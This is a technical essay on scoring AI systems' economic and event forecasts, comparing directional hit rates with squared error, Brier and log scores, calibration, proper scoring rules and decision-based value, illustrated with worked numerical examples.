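# Whether directional accuracy or calibrated magnitudes should judge AI systems' predictions

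## What can be scored in a forecast: direction, size and probability

Forecast evaluation, also called forecast verification, means comparing forecasts with what later happened and scoring how closely they match. Meteorologists have argued about how to do this since the 1880s, and economists, statisticians and traders have added other measures. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question because people act on large language models' forecasts of inflation, share prices and world events.

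Suppose a model forecasts next month's US inflation figure, and a bond trader buys or sells based on the forecast. When the statistics agency publishes the real number a few weeks later, the developer has to score the forecast. Developers use scores to rank models against each other, and can also use them as the reward that shapes a model in training. Different scores can give different rankings. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on events from a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Among the five models it highlighted, Claude Sonnet 4 came first on calibration error and third on the Brier score, both standard measures.

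### Three forms of forecast

A directional forecast is a prediction that a quantity will rise or fall, or land above or below a reference value, without specifying by how much. A point forecast is a single number, so it also predicts the magnitude of the change or of the difference from the reference. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome. If analysts expect prices to rise 0.2% next month, a model's forecast could be "more than 0.2%", "0.3%", or "a 65% chance of more than 0.2%".

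A forecaster can work out a number and a direction from a full set of probabilities, but can't recover the probabilities from the number and direction. Yang and colleagues illustrate this loss with an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. When converted to yes-or-no calls, both forecasts become "yes" and are right 60% of the time, although Bob is badly overconfident.

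Whether a directional forecast is right also depends on its reference point. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models forecast US economic releases before publication. For March 2026 retail sales, the professional consensus was a rise of 1.4%, the last forecast from OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.4%, and the official figure was 1.7%. GPT-5 was right that sales would rise but wrong about the direction relative to the consensus, because its forecast was below 1.4% and the official figure was above it. The comparison with the consensus is usually the relevant one for a trader, because market prices already reflect the consensus. Economists therefore use the surprise, which is the released value minus the consensus forecast.

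### Scoring a direction or a size

The hit rate, or directional accuracy, is the number of correct calls divided by the number of calls. Thirteen right out of twenty is 65%. (Meteorologists often use the same words for something else. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, defines "hit rate" in its verification guide as the share of actual events that the forecaster called. In its example of a year of rain forecasts that share is 82 out of 105 rainy days, or 78%, while the share of all calls that proved right is 83%.)

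A plain hit rate counts calls on tiny and huge moves equally. Zhao and colleagues also use a weighted version, which divides the total size of the market moves that a model called correctly by the total size of all the moves. A model that gets four moves of size 1 right and two moves of size 2 wrong has a hit rate of 67% and a weighted hit rate of 4/8, or 50%.

For point forecasts the most common measure is mean squared error. With forecasts x and outcomes y over n cases, it is

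(1/n) Σ (x − y)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.3 against an outcome of 0.1 contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Mean absolute error drops the squaring and averages the plain distances.

The choice between squared and absolute error can change which forecaster ranks first. A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean of the possible outcomes, and expected absolute error by reporting the median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process behind the values and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, compared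 with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on mean absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist did best when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. The statistician could have scored 0.86 on absolute error by reporting medians, but she hadn't been asked for them. Gneiting recommends either announcing the score in advance or naming the quantity wanted, such as a mean or a median.

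Differences in units can also distort a combined score. When Zhao and colleagues added up squared errors across sixteen US indicators, more than 99.99% of the total came from the five series that count jobs or houses, because those numbers are large. Existing home sales alone accounted for 45%, although by the researchers' estimate surprises in that series move share prices the least of the sixteen. Dividing by each series' average value did not fix this, because some monthly changes are close to zero, which makes a small miss enormous in relative terms. Their main score instead divides each surprise by the indicator's typical past surprise and weights it by how strongly that indicator's surprises have moved the stock market.

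### Scoring a probability

The Brier score applies squared error to probabilities. A forecast with stated probability p scores (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

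The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)

Higher scores are better here, though some authors flip the sign. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Both formulas are strictly proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief.

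The Brier score and the log score treat near-certain forecasts differently. The worst possible Brier score on one question is 1, while the log score can fall without limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and later successes cannot raise the average. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) shows this with forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better (lower) Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinitely bad log score. Which ranking is right depends on how much harm a false certainty does, and the formulas don't measure that harm.

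Both scores mix two properties that a developer may want to see separately. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events given 70%, about 70% should happen. The usual summary is expected calibration error. Sort the forecasts into groups of similar probability, take the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

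Σ (group size / n) × |share that happened − average forecast|

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of sixty events, of which 45 happen (75%), and a 20% probability to each of forty events, of which 12 happen (30%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result can change depending on how the analyst groups the forecasts.

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not, even if the stated probabilities are too high or too low. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the share of pairs, each made up of one event and one non-event, in which the event got the higher probability, with ties counting half. If two events got 0.6 and 0.4 and two non-events got 0.5 and 0.2, the event got the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the area is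 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

A model can have either property without the other. Take questions where half the events happen. A model that always says 50% has perfect calibration and no discrimination, and a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that does not. It sorts the cases perfectly, but its calibration error is 0.49 and its Brier score is 0.2401, hardly better than the model that knows nothing. Dimitriadis and colleagues split any average score of this kind into three parts:

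average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, here 0.25. For the 51/49 model, the sum is 0.2401 − 0.25 + 0.25. All of the model's loss comes from miscalibration, and a user with a record of its past forecasts could remove it by treating 51% as "yes" and 49% as "no".

### Why every score needs a benchmark

None of these numbers means much alone. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how G. K. Gilbert pointed out within two months that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts still had some value, because they caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms, while always saying "no tornado" would have caught none.

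Gilbert, the logician C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle each proposed a measure that gives no credit for lucky guesses. On Finley's data, Gilbert's measure came to 0.216, Peirce's to 0.523 and Doolittle's to 0.142, where 1 is perfect. So even if people agree that a forecast must beat chance, they still have to choose how to measure the margin.

The same trap waits in finance. If a share index rises on 55 days out of 100, a model that always says "up" has a 55% hit rate and knows nothing about any particular day. The benchmark forecast is the reference that a forecast has to beat, and the choice of it sets the difficulty of the test. "No change" and the long-run average are easy to compute and often easy to beat. A professional consensus or a market price is much harder, because it already contains most of what informed people know. A simple way to express the comparison is

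skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / benchmark's error)

so that a Brier score of 0.18 against the market's 0.20 is a skill of 0.10.

Benchmarks also correct for easy questions. Yang and colleagues note that the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours ahead, so a raw Brier score partly measures when the model answered. They compare each model with the market's probability at the same moment. The market is a strong benchmark, so models should not be expected to beat it by much. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a test of AI forecasting agents on prediction-market questions, puts the likely improvement in Brier score over a busy market at around 0.01 to 0.03. Distinguishing a difference of that size from luck takes a great many resolved questions.

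### Six releases and two forecasters

Judging forecasts by direction can rank forecasters differently from judging them by size, as an invented example shows. Six economic releases each differ from the consensus forecast by one or two units. Forecaster A always gets the direction of the surprise wrong but barely departs from the consensus. Forecaster B always gets the direction right but predicts a surprise three times too large. Someone who trusts the consensus predicts a surprise of zero each time.

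| | Surprise | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | +1 | −0.1 | +3 | 0 |
| Release 2 | −1 | +0.1 | −3 | 0 |
| Release 3 | +1 | −0.1 | +3 | 0 |
| Release 4 | −1 | +0.1 | −3 | 0 |
| Release 5 | +2 | −0.1 | +6 | 0 |
| Release 6 | −2 | +0.1 | −6 | 0 |
| Hit rate | | 0% | 100% | no call |
| Mean squared error | | 2.28 | 8 | 2 |

B misses by 2 on four releases and by 4 on the other two, so its mean squared error is (4 × 4 + 2 × 16)/6 = 8. A misses by 1.1 four times and by 2.1 twice, which gives about 2.28. B has a perfect hit rate and A has a hit rate of zero, but A's squared error is much lower than B's, and the person who predicted no change has the lowest of the three.

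Dividing B's numbers by three makes them match the surprises exactly, so the error falls to zero. No positive factor can correct A's numbers this way. Scaling them up increases the error, and shrinking them towards zero only brings it back towards 2. A's fault is in direction, whereas B's is in calibration, which for magnitudes means that predicted changes are on average neither too large nor too small.

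Zhao and colleagues give the general rule. Let κ be the overall size of the predicted surprises relative to the real ones, and φ their directional alignment, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1:

κ = √(Σx² / Σy²)  and  φ = Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²)

The forecaster's squared error, divided by the error of always predicting zero, is then 1 + κ² − 2κφ. The forecaster beats the consensus when this ratio is below 1, which happens exactly when κ is smaller than 2φ. B has κ = 3 and φ = 1, so its ratio is 4. A has κ of about 0.07 and φ of about −0.94, and because φ is negative, A would do worse than the consensus at any positive size. A forecaster of ordinary skill has to predict surprises much smaller than the real ones to keep its error low. With an alignment of 0.2, the best size for the predicted surprises is a fifth of the real ones, and anything above two fifths is worse than repeating the consensus.

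The example is unrealistically favorable to B because B always exaggerates by exactly a factor of three. Even so, the user has to learn that factor from past forecasts before using it to correct the next one. Similarly, a user who knew that A always got the direction wrong could reverse its forecasts, and multiplying them by −10 would reduce A's error to 0.33. Six releases are weak evidence for either correction, since random guessing would get all six directions right one time in 64, and all six wrong just as often.

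What the user does with the forecast also matters. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a teaching case for economics lecturers, uses a series that rises by 0.5 every period. One forecast predicts a change of −0.5 each time and has a mean squared error of 1. The other predicts +100.5 and has a mean squared error of 10,000. An investor who only has to choose between buying and selling should prefer the second because it gets the direction right, but it could ruin an investor who stakes more when the predicted rise is larger.

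### Three candidate standards

A developer could judge a model by direction, using a hit rate against a suitable benchmark, or by proper scoring rules, which also take the stated probabilities into account. A third option is the value of information, which is the gain in a user's expected payoff from deciding with the forecast instead of without it. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches the outcome, from its value, meaning how much it benefits the people who use it. A forecast can have high quality but little value. CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use to anyone.

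Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice, and each has a weakness. Theory can establish what a score rewards in the long run, but only under assumptions that real forecasters may not meet. Decades of economists' forecasts show which measures were associated with profit, but people made those forecasts, not AI models. Backtests, which simulate how a forecast or trading rule would have done on past data, are easy to run and plentiful, but a language model may have read the outcomes during training. Live tests avoid that problem, but results come slowly because there are only a handful of releases a month. Training experiments show what a model learns when it is rewarded according to a given score, and experiments with users show whether a better-scoring forecast leads people to better decisions.

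## What a hit rate and a proper scoring rule reward in theory

A forecaster who knows how predictions will be scored can work out which report has the best expected score, and the scoring method rewards that report. If that report differs from what the forecaster believes, the method encourages misreporting, and a developer who trains a model with it risks teaching the model to misreport.

### Proper scoring rules

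Let q be the probability that a forecaster believes and p the probability it states. Write S(p, 1) for its reward if the event happens and S(p, 0) for its reward if the event does not. Its expected reward is

S(p; q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)

A scoring rule is proper if S(q; q) ≥ S(p; q) for every p and q, so that no other report scores better than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. For penalties, where lower is better, the inequality is reversed.

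The Brier score is strictly proper because its expected value separates into two parts:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can do nothing about the first part. The second is zero only if it states what it believes.

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In 1956, John McCarthy stated the general condition for a scoring rule to reward honest forecasts. The condition only covers forecasters who care about their expected score. A contestant who gains nothing from coming second may still do better by exaggerating.

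### The convex curve behind every proper score

McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage found that every proper score comes from a convex function, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a rigorous and more general version. For a yes-or-no event, and setting aside some technical conditions, a single formula covers every proper score:

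S(p, o) = G(p) + (o − p)G′(p)

Here o is again 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, G is a convex function of the stated probability, and G′ is its slope. The forecaster expects o to average q, so its expected reward is

S(p; q) = G(p) + (q − p)G′(p)

A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score equal to the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve G at p. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so the forecaster's highest possible expected score is G(q), which it reaches by stating q. If the curve bends everywhere, each line touches it at only one point, so the score is strictly proper.

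The gap between the curve and the line is the expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting. If we negate the Brier penalty to make it a reward, its curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p) and the gap is (p − q)². For the log score, the curve is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The converse of the theorem also holds. Any convex function of this kind produces a proper score, so there are infinitely many proper scores, and they penalize mistakes differently. The curve for the log score bends much more sharply near 0 and 1 than in the middle, while the Brier curve bends equally everywhere. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and compare forecasts of 0.1% and 5% by how much their expected loss exceeds that of a 2% forecast. The 0.1% forecast does better under the Brier score,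 with an excess of 0.0004 against 0.0009, but worse under the log score, with 0.041 against 0.012.

More data would not settle that disagreement. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, a forecaster with the true probabilities comes out ahead under every proper score in the long run, but proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however many outcomes the evaluator collects. Real models are all imperfect, so a developer who has decided to use a proper score still has to choose one. (Each proper score for a yes-or-no event also amounts to a particular mixture of simple decision problems, which gives one basis for choosing.)

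### Alice, Bob and the linear penalty

Alice said 60% and Bob said 100% for an event with a true chance of 60%. They had the same hit rate, but their expected Brier scores differ, which Yang and colleagues calculate as 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob. The difference of 0.16 is (1 − 0.6)², the penalty for Bob's overconfidence.

The table adds two more reports on the same event and a third score, the linear penalty |p − o|, which is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

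| Stated probability | Expected hit rate | Expected Brier score | Expected linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 40% | 0.252 | 0.502 |
| 51% | 60% | 0.248 | 0.498 |
| 60% (Alice) | 60% | 0.240 | 0.480 |
| 100% (Bob) | 60% | 0.400 | 0.400 |

A hit rate with a cut at one half is proper because no report beats the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because every report between 51% and 100% scores the same. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, its curve is the larger of p and 1 − p, a V with its lowest point at one half. Each arm is straight, so the line that touches it at 60% also touches it at 100%. If the event has a 60% chance of happening, moving the report from 49% to 51% raises the expected hit rate by twenty points.

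Training a model on hits alone therefore rewards neither exaggeration nor sensible probabilities, so the confidence the model expresses comes from something other than the reward.

The linear penalty is worse because it rewards exaggeration. Its expected value here is 0.6 − 0.2p, which falls as p rises, so Alice expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports her honest 60% and 0.40 if she says 100%. The best report is 100% for any belief above one half and zero for any belief below it. The linear penalty is therefore improper, even though minimizing the average distance from the outcome sounds natural.

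Gneiting and Raftery show a similar failure for forecasts of a continuous quantity. If the reward is the probability density the forecaster placed on the outcome, someone who believes the outcome follows a standard bell curve expects a reward of about 0.28 for reporting that curve and nearly 0.40 for reporting a very narrow band around its center.

Even a proper score can become improper when an evaluator divides it by a benchmark's score. Take the earlier skill formula on a single question where the market's probability is 80% and the model's own estimate is 60%. The market's Brier score will be 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The model's error therefore counts sixteen times as much when the event happens, and the model maximizes its expected skill by reporting 96%. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper for this reason, and that Murphy showed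 in 1973 that forecasters gain less from this kind of hedging on the Brier skill score as the number of independent forecasts grows. Murphy's result applies when the evaluator divides one average score by the other. Averaging the ratios from each question would keep the distortion at any sample size. Subtracting the market's score keeps the score proper, because the model's report cannot change the amount subtracted.

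### What squared and absolute error elicit

Most economic forecasts are single numbers. A score elicits a quantity, such as the mean, if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting that quantity.

A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean, because the expected squared error of a report x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − mean)², and only the second term depends on x.

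A forecaster judged on absolute error does best, on average, by reporting the median. Raising a forecast slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast has half the probability on each side. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, the median on each day was 0.455 times the mean, which is how the pessimist could narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error.

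The mean and the median can even have opposite signs, so two forecasters with the same beliefs can predict opposite directions if they are scored differently. Suppose a price has a 60% chance of rising by 1 and a 40% chance of falling by 2. The median change is +1 and the mean change is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A forecaster scored on absolute error should report the median, which has an expected error of 1.2, compared with 1.44 for the mean. A forecaster scored on squared error should report the mean, which has an expected error of 2.16, compared with 3.6 for the median.

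### What directional scores elicit

Under a plain hit rate, the expected score for calling "up" is the probability of a rise, and the expected score for calling "down" is the probability of a fall. Leaving aside cases of no change, a forecaster maximizes the expected score by calling "up" whenever a rise is more likely than not, or equivalently, whenever the median change is positive.

Now weight each hit by the size of the move. Calling "up" earns, on average, the size of the rises times how often they occur, and calling "down" earns the same for falls:

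expected credit for "up" − expected credit for "down" = E[size of rises] − E[size of falls] = E[change]

with zero entered for the size of a rise when the price falls, and the reverse. The forecaster should call "up" whenever the mean change is positive.

In the example, a plain hit rate rewards "up" and a size-weighted hit rate rewards "down". Over 100 such cases, the expected outcome is 60 price rises of 1 and 40 falls of 2, so the sizes of the moves add up to 140.

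| | Always "up" | Always "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hit rate | 60% | 40% |
| Size-weighted hit rate | 60/140 = 43% | 80/140 = 57% |
| Profit from trading one unit each time | −20 | +20 |

A plain hit rate suits someone who wins or loses a fixed amount on each bet, and a size-weighted one suits a trader who holds the same position each time and gains or loses the size of the move. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011) argue in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* that directional forecasts can provide a useful measure of economic value if the score accounts for the size of the realized moves as well as their sign. If outcomes are symmetric around their center, the mean and the median coincide and both scores reward the same call. The scores conflict when large moves tend to go one way and frequent moves the other, and the forecaster with the better plain hit rate can then lose money.

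*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows how directional scores relate to ordinary errors. For any threshold, a forecast counts as a miss if it and the outcome fall on opposite sides. Adding up the misses over every possible threshold gives the absolute error. If each miss is weighted by the distance between the outcome and the threshold, the total is half the squared error. A plain hit rate uses only the threshold at zero from the first sum, and a size-weighted hit rate uses only the threshold at zero from the second. Both ignore all other thresholds, so they score forecasts of +0.1 and +10 the same, because those forecasts differ only at thresholds between 0.1 and 10.

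Zhao and colleagues defend their size-weighted score by arguing that a few large events can dominate squared error, and that the sign of the predicted return determines whether a trader's position makes money. They use a reference value of 0.5, the expected score of calls unrelated to the outcome. This is the right reference for coin flips, but a model that makes the same call every day can beat it. In the example above, always predicting "down" would score 0.57.

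A size-weighted hit rate divides by the total size of the moves, so what it rewards also depends on the number of events. With only one event, the size cancels out, leaving a plain hit or miss. The score rewards predicting the sign of the mean only when there are enough events for the total to be fairly stable.

A related conflict arises when someone combines several forecasts into one. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) compares two ways of combining AI advisers' numerical forecasts, taking the sign of the average and taking the most common direction. When the advisers agreed less, the sign of the average was right 44.1% of the time and the most common direction 54.3%. When they agreed more, both were right 53.2% of the time. An average gives more weight to advisers who predict large moves, so one large forecast can outweigh several small ones in the opposite direction. The size of the effect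 is uncertain, because the gain in the average's accuracy from low to high agreement ranged from −3 to +17 percentage points across four batches of data. Still, an evaluator who reports "directional accuracy" for a group of models needs to say how they turned the numbers into a direction.

### How little a hit rate reveals about size

Multiplying every forecast by 100 changes neither kind of hit rate. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) works out the consequence for outcomes and forecasts that both follow a bell curve centered on zero. If r is the correlation between them, then

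hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.1 gives a hit rate of 53.2%, 0.2 gives 56.4% and 0.5 gives 66.7%. Under these assumptions, a developer can convert either measure into the other.

In the formula, the hit rate does not depend on the size of the predictions. The formula's r is the same as the directional alignment φ in the rule from Zhao and colleagues, so a model with a 56.4% hit rate has an alignment of 0.2. By that rule, if its predictions are a fifth as large as the real moves, its squared error is 0.96 times that of always predicting zero. With the same hit rate, the ratio rises to 1.6 if the predictions are as large as the real moves and to 8.8 if they are three times as large.

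### Why calibration alone is not enough

It would be a mistake to conclude that a developer should simply score calibration. Murphy's 1973 split of the Brier score shows why. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let group k contain n_k of the n forecasts, all stating p_k, and let f_k be the share of its events that happened. Let f be the share that happened overall, known as the base rate. Then

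Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which correspond to miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty in the earlier split. Despite its name, reliability is better when it is lower. Resolution measures how far the groups' actual outcome rates differ from the base rate.

The earlier model gave 70% to sixty events, of which 45 happened, and 20% to forty events, of which 12 happened, so the base rate is 57%. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0055, resolution is 0.6 × 0.18² + 0.4 × 0.27² = 0.0486, and uncertainty is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.2451. The Brier score is therefore 0.0055 − 0.0486 + 0.2451 = 0.202.

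A rival model that predicts 57% every time scores 0.2451. It is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one event from another. Its calibration error is 0, compared with 0.07 for the first model, so it ranks higher on that measure. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts built from the historical record are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely. They say the aim of probabilistic forecasting is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

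A hit rate rewards resolution only when it moves a forecast across 50%. In the example, the first model is right on 45 of its "yes" calls and 28 of its "no" calls, or 73%, against 57% for the rival. Suppose instead that half of all events have a 95% chance and half have a 55% chance. A model that knows which is which calls "yes" every time, and so does a model that only knows the 75% base rate. Both have a hit rate of 75%, but the better-informed model has an expected Brier score of 0.1475, against 0.1875 for the other. The same happens with rare events, where a model might correctly raise its estimate from 1% to 30% without calling "yes". Finley's tornado forecasts suffered from a version of this problem, with a lower share of correct calls than always predicting "no tornado".

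### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters by whether they foresaw a crash, a crisis or a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after they had failed to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Similarly, the press attributed superior ability to the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis.

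Scoring only the extreme cases can put the worst forecaster first, even if those are the cases that matter. Lerch and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. An informed forecaster reported the signal, an uninformed one always predicted zero, the long-run average, and an "extremist" reported the signal plus 2.5.

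| | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but the best on the highest outcomes. Outcomes that high usually require a lot of luck as well as a high signal. When the outcome is 2, the signal averages 0.67, so the informed forecaster's prediction is on average 1.33 too low, while the extremist's, at 3.17, is 1.17 too high. The informed forecaster could not have known in advance that the noise would be so high. The researchers found the same reversal when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and were judged by the log score.

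The reversal depends on how predictable the outcome is. When the signal is strong and the noise is weak, the informed forecaster also wins on the extreme cases. The problem is most serious for outcomes that are hard to forecast, including most asset prices and economic surprises. A developer who tested models only on the largest market moves would favor models that always predict large moves.

The underlying fault is weighting a proper score by the outcome. If the evaluator multiplies each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, a forecaster who believes the density is g(y) does best by reporting one proportional to w(y)g(y), which exaggerates the chance of the outcomes the evaluator weights most heavily. Scoring only the extreme cases has this effect because it gives them a weight of one and all other cases a weight of zero.

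Weighting by the size of the move has the same effect. This is acceptable in a size-weighted hit rate because the forecaster reports only a direction, and a trader can sensibly want the sign of the mean. Applying those weights to a Brier score would be a mistake. In the example with a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −2, the forecaster would minimize the expected weighted score, 0.6 × 1 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × 2 × p², by stating a 43% chance of a rise. A user who took this as a probability would wrongly think a fall more likely than a rise.

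Weighted proper scores can emphasize extreme outcomes while still scoring every case. For a forecast of a whole distribution, an evaluator can take the stated probability that the outcome will be at or below some threshold, compute its Brier score, and add up the results over all thresholds. This gives the continuous ranked probability score, a standard proper score for numerical quantities. In the weighted version, the evaluator gives extra weight to high thresholds, fixed in advance. Because every case still counts, a forecaster who always predicts disaster scores badly whenever none occurs. When Lerch and colleagues put weight only on thresholds above 1.64, which marks off the highest 5% of outcomes, the informed forecaster scored 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

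These scores need full distributions, and the researchers saw no obvious equivalent for single numbers. *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts* (Bürgi, 2025) proposes statistical tests of directional forecasts for cases where getting extreme events wrong is especially harmful. Bürgi applied the tests to point forecasts from a long-running survey of professional forecasters and found that the forecasts' predictive value up to two quarters ahead did not come mainly from extreme values.

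Someone who cares mainly about extremes may not need a weighted score to find the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct bell curve with a rival distribution that had the same mean and variance but fatter tails. Tests using the ordinary log score on all the data were competitive with those using tail-weighted scores at detecting that the bell curve was better. One theoretical reason is that the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on that ratio is the most powerful way to decide between two fully specified distributions.

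## Scoring a forecast by the decisions it improves

An evaluator can choose among proper scores by looking at how people use the forecasts. To calculate the value of information, or what a user gains from having the forecast, the evaluator must know which actions the user can take and what each one costs.

### The flood barrier

Suppose a shop stands beside a river. Each week the owner can pay 10 to put up a barrier that prevents all flood damage. A flood without the barrier costs 100. A model puts the chance of a flood at 0.02 in half the weeks and at 0.28 in the other half. Both probabilities are correct, so floods come in 15% of weeks.

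Without a forecast, the owner's best policy is to protect the shop every week, which costs 10 a week, because never protecting it costs an average of 15. With the forecast, she can leave the barrier down in low-risk weeks, when the expected damage is 2, and put it up in high-risk weeks, when the expected damage without the barrier would be 28. Her average weekly cost falls to (2 + 10)/2 = 6, so the forecast saves her an average of 4 a week.

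If the model gives only a directional call, it predicts "no flood" every week, because both probabilities are below one half. That call is right 85% of the time. An owner who follows it never protects the shop and pays 15 a week on average, which is 5 more than she would pay with no forecast.

| | Average weekly cost | Gain over no forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always protect (best policy without a forecast) | 10 | 0 |
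| Follow the "no flood" call | 15 | −5 |
| Act on the probabilities | 6 | 4 |
| Know every flood in advance | 1.5 | 8.5 |

(An owner who understood how the model arrived at its calls would ignore them, and they would then be worth zero. The loss of 5 comes from taking them at face value.)

In general, protecting the shop costs C and leaving it unprotected costs pL on average, where p is the chance of a flood and L is the damage it would cause. The owner should protect the shop when p is above C/L, the cost–loss ratio, which is 0.1 here. Other users of the same forecast have other ratios, and it helps only those whose ratio lies between 0.02 and 0.28. If the barrier cost 1, the owner would put it up every week whatever the forecast, and if it cost 50, she would never put it up, so the forecast would be worth nothing to her in either case.

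Errors in a probability therefore matter to a user only when they carry it across that user's threshold. Compare two flawed models of the same river:

| | Low-risk weeks | High-risk weeks | Expected Brier score | Owner's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.111 | 6 |
| Model X | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.164 | 6 |
| Model Y | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.129 | 15 |

Model X exaggerates so badly that even a constant forecast of 0.15 would have a better Brier score, 0.128. Yet the owner makes the right decision every week when she uses X. Model Y is exactly right half the time and has a better Brier score than X, but its forecasts for the high-risk weeks fall just below her threshold, so using it costs her 9 a week more. Y is the better model for an owner whose barrier costs 50. With Y she never puts up the barrier and pays 15 a week, while with X she puts it up in every high-risk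 week and pays 26.

### Proper scores as averages over decisions

The Brier score ranks Y above X because it averages over many users, and the shop owner is only one of them. To see how, measure each user's loss against someone who knows the outcome in advance. A barrier that turns out to be needless wastes 10. A flood without a barrier loses 90, since the protection would have cost 10 anyway. Dividing by 100 gives 0.1 and 0.9. For a user with threshold c, the penalty on a single forecast is

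- c, if the forecast is above c and the event does not happen
- 1 − c, if the forecast is at or below c and the event happens
- 0 otherwise

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, recount how the statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scores for a yes-or-no event are weighted averages of these penalties over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

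score = ∫ w(c) × (penalty at threshold c) dc

The weights w(c) can represent the mix of users the forecaster wants to serve. The score is strictly proper if every part of the range gets some weight.

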